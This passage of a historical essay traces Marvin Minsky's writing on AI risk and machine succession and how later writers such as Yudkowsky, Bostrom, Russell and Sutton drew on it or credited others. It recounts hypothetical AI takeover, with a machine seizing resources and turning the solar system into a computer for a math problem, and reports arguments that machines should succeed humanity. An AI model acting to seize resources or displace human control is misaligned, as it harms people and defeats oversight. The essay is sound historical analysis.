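Minsky's views don't seem to have kept him from receiving honours. The National Academy of Engineering elected him in 1989, five years after the afterword, and he won the Japan Prize in 1990. After the robots essay, he received the Benjamin Franklin Medal in 2001 and a Dan David Prize in 2014, the latter in a category for work on the future. *Scientific American* ran Horgan's profile of him in 1993 and his own essay the year after, so its editors seem to have thought his opinions would attract readers.

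The prizes mostly rewarded work Minsky had done decades earlier, so they don't show how influential he was when he received them. His influence on research declined. By 1993 he was complaining that AI researchers had "physics envy", meaning they wanted to reduce the mind to a few simple formulas, and that he could not get them to see the importance of combining methods.

Other developments explain this better than uploading does. The forecasts of the 1960s had failed, programs built on hand-written knowledge had proved narrow and fragile, and younger researchers were getting results from statistics and neural networks. In a passage from Bernstein's profile, included in the collection of quotations *Marvin Minsky*, Minsky recalls the "naive idea" that a big enough network, connected at random, might learn to picture things for itself. He rejected it because he decided that it was either a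 bad idea or would take "thousands or millions of neurons", more than he could afford. Today's leading AI systems are networks with many billions of adjustable connections, though they are not random in the way he imagined.

Comparisons with his contemporaries also suggest that Minsky's opinions about the future did not cause his programme to lose ground. If they had, McCarthy's programme of formal logic should have done better, but it lost ground too. Moravec expressed stronger views on machine successors than Minsky and went on building robots at Carnegie Mellon University. Minsky's views could still have lost him a grant or a good student, but nobody seems to have recorded such a case.

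Minsky's reputation for outrageous remarks probably led people to stop listening closely. He could say almost anything without getting into trouble, because his friends would explain that he might not mean it. This helped him when he called a journalist a racist for preferring human science, but it probably also made it harder to get people to take a warning seriously.

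## Whether writers on AI risk drew on him

Some writers on AI risk acknowledged learning from Minsky. Yudkowsky took the Riemann hypothesis example from him. Drexler, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that talking to Minsky around 1990 "sharpened my understanding" of the problem. In most other mentions, writers either name him because his standing as a founder of the field makes the worry sound respectable, or cite an old essay of his that they found long after meeting the same idea elsewhere.

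A reference list does not show whether a writer learned an idea from Minsky, cited him for authority, or found him after already making the same point, but there are other signs. A writer who learned the idea from Minsky must have come across it before using it, and probably had no easier source. If the writer cited him for authority, the reasoning would be just as good without the citation. If the writer found him afterwards, the writer's earlier work will already make the point.

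### Which *True Names* Yudkowsky read

The 1984 afterword had a good chance of reaching young readers, because Bluejay sold it with a popular story and printed "Afterword by Marvin Minsky" on the front cover of Vinge's book. Gillogly told a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts that he owned a copy (*Re*, 1995).

Yudkowsky also discovered the subject through Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he described borrowing "True Names" from a library. On page 47 he read a sentence about human history reaching "a kind of singularity", and thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." He published his first essay on the singularity a few months later. If his copy had contained the afterword, he would have read Minsky's warning at the start.

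Yudkowsky quotes from the foreword to *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection that Baen Books published in November 1987, and almost certainly not from the Bluejay edition of "True Names". Worlds Without End lists five stories and an extract from a novel in the collection, with nothing by Minsky. Author Wars mentions introductions by Vinge and an afterword to a different story, "Long Shot". The page number, 47, also fits the collection, where "True Names" comes second. The quoted sentence reads like Vinge's commentary on the story, but page 47 of the Bluejay edition would fall in the middle of the plot.

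At first, Yudkowsky was more excited than frightened by Vinge's ideas. In 1998, when he was almost 19, he was sure that superintelligent minds would be ethical, but he accepted that they might take people apart for their atoms. "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater", he asked. This is close to Minsky's attitude to machine successors, though bleaker than anything in Minsky's 1994 essay.

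Yudkowsky was already giving talks about Friendly AI when he met Minsky in the autumn of 2000, so it was not Minsky who changed his mind. But the meeting may have affected what he wrote next. According to the version history of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky put the first draft online in January 2001 and added most of the material over the next five months.

### Points credited to other people

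Later writers often credited someone else with a point that Minsky had also made. Examples include *Creating Friendly AI*, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues' *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want.

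| Work | Point that Minsky also made | Whom the writer credits |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* | Someone could replace a brain one cell at a time | Moravec |
| *Existential Risks* | A machine might turn the solar system into a computer to solve a mathematical problem | Yudkowsky |
| Yudkowsky and colleagues | Machines that improve themselves could soon leave people far behind | Good, in 1965 |
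| *AI Risk & Opportunity* | A machine may want resources as a means to something else | Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) |
| Russell, *Human Compatible* | A machine can achieve the purpose we gave it and still not give us what we want | Norbert Wiener, in 1960 |

Most of this is fair, because the others came first. Good published a year before Minsky. In the late 1970s, several years before *The Society of Mind*, Moravec described surgically moving a mind out of its brain. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave his warning about purposes 24 years before the afterword. Ryan's novel, about a program that spreads through computer networks and learns to protect itself and gather resources, came out 13 years before Drexler heard the remark about chess.

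Bostrom's example, by contrast, did come from Minsky. Within two years of the meeting, it appeared without Minsky's name in Bostrom's paper, the most influential early paper on human extinction. Bostrom imagined the machine "killing the person who asked the question" and referred readers to an early version of Yudkowsky's paper. His 104 references include Drexler, Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil, but not Minsky. Yudkowsky had said in February 2001 that he would credit Minsky, but he left Minsky out of his own reference list, and his opening discussion attributes the example only to "a skeptic".

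Influence between friends can also go uncited. Minsky taught Drexler and wrote an afterword for Vinge, and Kurzweil called him a mentor, so three of the writers Bostrom did cite had learned or could have learned from him. But friendship does not show who influenced whom. Minsky, for example, got the term "mind-children" from Moravec.

### Finding him in 2012

In March 2012 Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, had assistants help him search for early writing about AI risk. *AI risk bibliography (draft)* lists the afterword, which someone looked up on Minsky's website on 26 March. Muehlhauser posted *AI Risk & Opportunity* five days later.

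Muehlhauser's timeline has an entry for each new idea up to 1993, but none for Minsky. Muehlhauser mentioned him once, in brackets after "With Folded Hands", among other works about how hard it is to give machines human values. He left out Minsky's 1966 passage on self-improving programs.

When a reader asked whether the history was worth writing, Muehlhauser replied that it could reduce "unwarranted hero worship". He added that there had been a remote chance of finding a good idea that was new to him, but he had not found one. The afterword was one of the works he had collected, so this is fairly direct evidence that he found no good new ideas in it.

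He may have missed that writers on AI risk usually assume people have values, however complicated, whereas Minsky doubted that people have definite wishes. *History of AI Risk Thought*, a wiki article that summarises Muehlhauser's series, compares this part of the afterword with Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition", in which a machine works out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The comparison is a good one, but it points out a similarity and doesn't claim that Minsky influenced Yudkowsky. Minsky had also warned about asking a machine what we really want, which is what Yudkowsky was recommending.

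Another commenter complained that Muehlhauser had made a "cherry picked set" by leaving out everyone who wasn't worried. That isn't a fault in a list of who first had which idea, but it means others can use the list to show that the worry is old, not that many researchers shared it.

### The use of a founder's name

Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that the pioneers of AI had mostly not considered that their work might be dangerous. In an endnote he listed some exceptions, including Wiener, Good and the MIT computer scientist Edward Fredkin, and added that by 1984 Minsky was writing about many of the main worries, which is a fair description of the afterword. But the book came out two years after Muehlhauser's search and more than a decade after Bostrom's first papers on the subject, so here too Minsky was a precursor rather than an influence.

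Muehlhauser later featured Minsky more prominently. After the blogger Scott Alexander published a list in May 2015 of AI researchers who took the risk seriously, Muehlhauser followed up with a post introducing Minsky as "another AI scientist" who had been thinking about the matter for a long time. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, describes the appeal of citing Minsky in its summary of the post: "Minsky's status as an AI pioneer lends credibility to early risk concerns".

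Muehlhauser also credited Minsky with the argument that seizing resources is a natural subgoal of "almost any final goal". But as Drexler remembered the conversation, Minsky had talked about only one goal, playing perfect chess. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued that very different goals would also lead to seizing resources. Minsky's comparison with a thirsty baby suggests that he saw a general pattern, but he is not known to have argued for one. But Muehlhauser also set out Minsky's failed predictions in detail in his 2016 study of AI forecasts.

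In *Human Compatible*, Russell mentioned Minsky in replying to critics who say that people who worry about AI are Luddites, after the English workers who smashed machines. He wrote that this would be an odd word for Turing, Wiener and Minsky, or for Elon Musk and Bill Gates. The reply depends on what these men did for technology, so it would work equally well whatever Minsky's reasons for worrying had been. It answers the charge of hating machines but does not show that the worry is correct.

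In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Alexander admired how Russell "somehow makes risk from superintelligence not sound weird". He contrasted this with *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom openly explored outrageous possibilities, such as an AI converting the whole Earth into computronium. Minsky's own example is essentially the same, so he is awkward to cite for anyone who wants the subject to sound normal.

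### The unused theory

Writers on AI risk drew on a few paragraphs of Minsky's and a thought experiment. No major argument about AI risk seems to depend on his 1994 essay or on the Society of Mind theory, to which he devoted far more time.

One reason is probably that these writers picture a different kind of machine. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell usually start from an agent that has a single set of preferences and chooses the action that best satisfies them. In Minsky's theory, a mind has many agencies that interrupt and overrule each other, and no single goal governs them all. His best-known contribution to the subject, the example of a machine told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, therefore concerns a machine that would hardly count as a mind under his own theory. In a machine built on his plan, one part might get bored with the problem and another might object to the resources it was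 using.

A machine built as a society of agencies wouldn't necessarily be safe, since people have conflicting motives and still do terrible things. Designers of a single-minded machine need to get one goal right, but here they would also need to know which agencies will prevail when they conflict, and whether the same ones will still prevail after the machine has learned more or redesigned itself.

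Researchers who want to make AI more capable have shown more interest in the theory. In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues tested what they called a "society of minds" approach, in which several copies of a language model answered the same question, read one another's answers, and revised their own over several rounds. The final answers were more accurate in arithmetic and on matters of fact. That year Mingchen Zhuge and colleagues linked as many as 129 models into what they called societies of mind. But Minsky wanted to explain intelligence by building it from parts that had none. A language model can already hold a conversation, so these systems use the name of his theory more than its main idea.

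Most writers who discuss the 1994 essay are critics, such as Geraci and Carrico, who treat it as an example of a belief they find religious. Writers who want to quote a scientist who favours machine successors generally choose Moravec, who wrote books on the subject and was more explicit about what would happen to people.

### Two histories of AI risk

Minsky appears in two competing accounts of where the worry about AI came from. In the one Muehlhauser and Russell prefer, it began with the people who knew computers best. Turing wrote in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" at some stage. Wiener, Good and Minsky later raised the same worry, so people can't dismiss it as something outsiders got from films.

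Minsky's concerns are strong evidence for this account because he helped found the field and published them in both 1966 and 1984. But they don't show what the founders as a group thought. Shannon and McCarthy, who proposed the Dartmouth workshop with him, were both much less worried. Minsky is not known to have done any research on how to control AI. If his reputation is a reason to believe his warnings, it is also a reason to take seriously his view that robots should inherit the Earth, which people who quote the warnings do not usually mention.

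*The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, takes its name from the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members and ideas, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and are behind the race to build machines that can do anything a person can. On their account, people who promise a paradise run by AI and people who fear extinction belong to the same tradition, and both draw attention away from the harm that AI systems already do.

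Some of the best evidence for a transhumanist origin comes from insiders. Muehlhauser wrote that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed many ideas first proposed on the extropians' mailing list, which started in 1991. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom classed humanity surviving but never reaching a "posthuman" state as a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, and he cited his own *Transhumanist FAQ*. Someone without transhumanist hopes would be unlikely to put those two outcomes in the same category.

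Minsky fits Gebru and Torres's account in several ways. He advised the Extropy Institute, supported cryonics and wanted people to leave biology behind. He was also both hopeful and fearful about AI. The link with eugenics is weaker. In a 1994 essay he asked what sorts of people there should be, as eugenicists had, but the essay is about people rebuilding themselves, and he did not propose that anyone should decide who may have children.

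The dates are a bigger problem, because Minsky wrote about self-improving programs in 1966, more than twenty years before the extropians organised. He can't have got the idea from them, though he could have influenced them. People also don't need to be transhumanists to fear being replaced. As Muehlhauser's timeline records, the novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world", and urged people to destroy them all.

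Transhumanists also disagree about whether to fear superior machines. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes Bostrom's fears as basically "evolutionary", since a superintelligent system would amount to a new form of life. Minsky had made much the same forecast and welcomed it. An essay for IEET, an institute that Bostrom helped found, criticises his idea of existential risk from a position like Minsky's, calling it "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because he treats radical change as a threat rather than an opportunity. The shared background that Gebru and Torres describe can explain why both men thought superior machines so important, but not why Bostrom wanted to prevent what Minsky looked forward to.

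### Who wants successors now

Richard Sutton is probably the most eminent living scientist to defend machine succession. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession was inevitable, for four reasons:

1. Humanity has no single government or agreed view of how the world should be run.
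2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power would pass to AI or to people who had enhanced themselves with it. He thought people could choose whether to see the machines as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

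The first and last of Sutton's four points are the weakest. Countries without a common government have agreed to limit nuclear weapons and phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, so disagreement does not make every technology unstoppable. And the most intelligent people do not generally rule the rest of us. Sutton must further assume that machines will become so much more intelligent than people that this pattern no longer applies, which may well happen. Even if all four points are true, they only support a forecast and don't give anyone a reason to be proud.

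Sutton's conclusion closely resembles Minsky's, including the comparison with children and the treatment of enhanced people and independent machines as one outcome. But when Sutton spoke about succession in 2023, he quoted Moravec. He does cite Minsky in his textbook with Andrew Barto, which discusses Minsky's early work on learning machines, including the problem of deciding which of many past actions deserves the credit for a success. The two disagree about how to build AI. Minsky spent decades trying to build human knowledge into programs, and Sutton argued in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) that such attempts are always outperformed in the end by general methods that use more computing power.

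Others have reached similar views without visibly drawing on Minsky. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the conversation, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of being "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds. Minsky had called Horgan a racist for much the same reason in 1993. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella argues that people should aim to build a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and valuable in itself that we would be glad to let it decide the future. He held a meeting on the idea in San Francisco in June 2025.

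Yudkowsky is now among the leading opponents. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent machines built by anything like present methods would kill everyone and pursue ends that nobody would value. In October 2025 the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe and the public strongly supports building it. The same month Jan Kulveit, who studies AI alignment, suggested that belief in succession spreads partly because it comforts people who are building something they think might end humanity.

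Neither side of this dispute seems to draw on Minsky much, although supporters could quote the 1994 essay and opponents the 1984 afterword. The afterword would be particularly awkward for Faggella, because people have to know what they value to judge whether a successor is worthy. If they are as bad at that as Minsky thought, they may approve the wrong machine, and by then it will be too powerful for them to reverse the decision.
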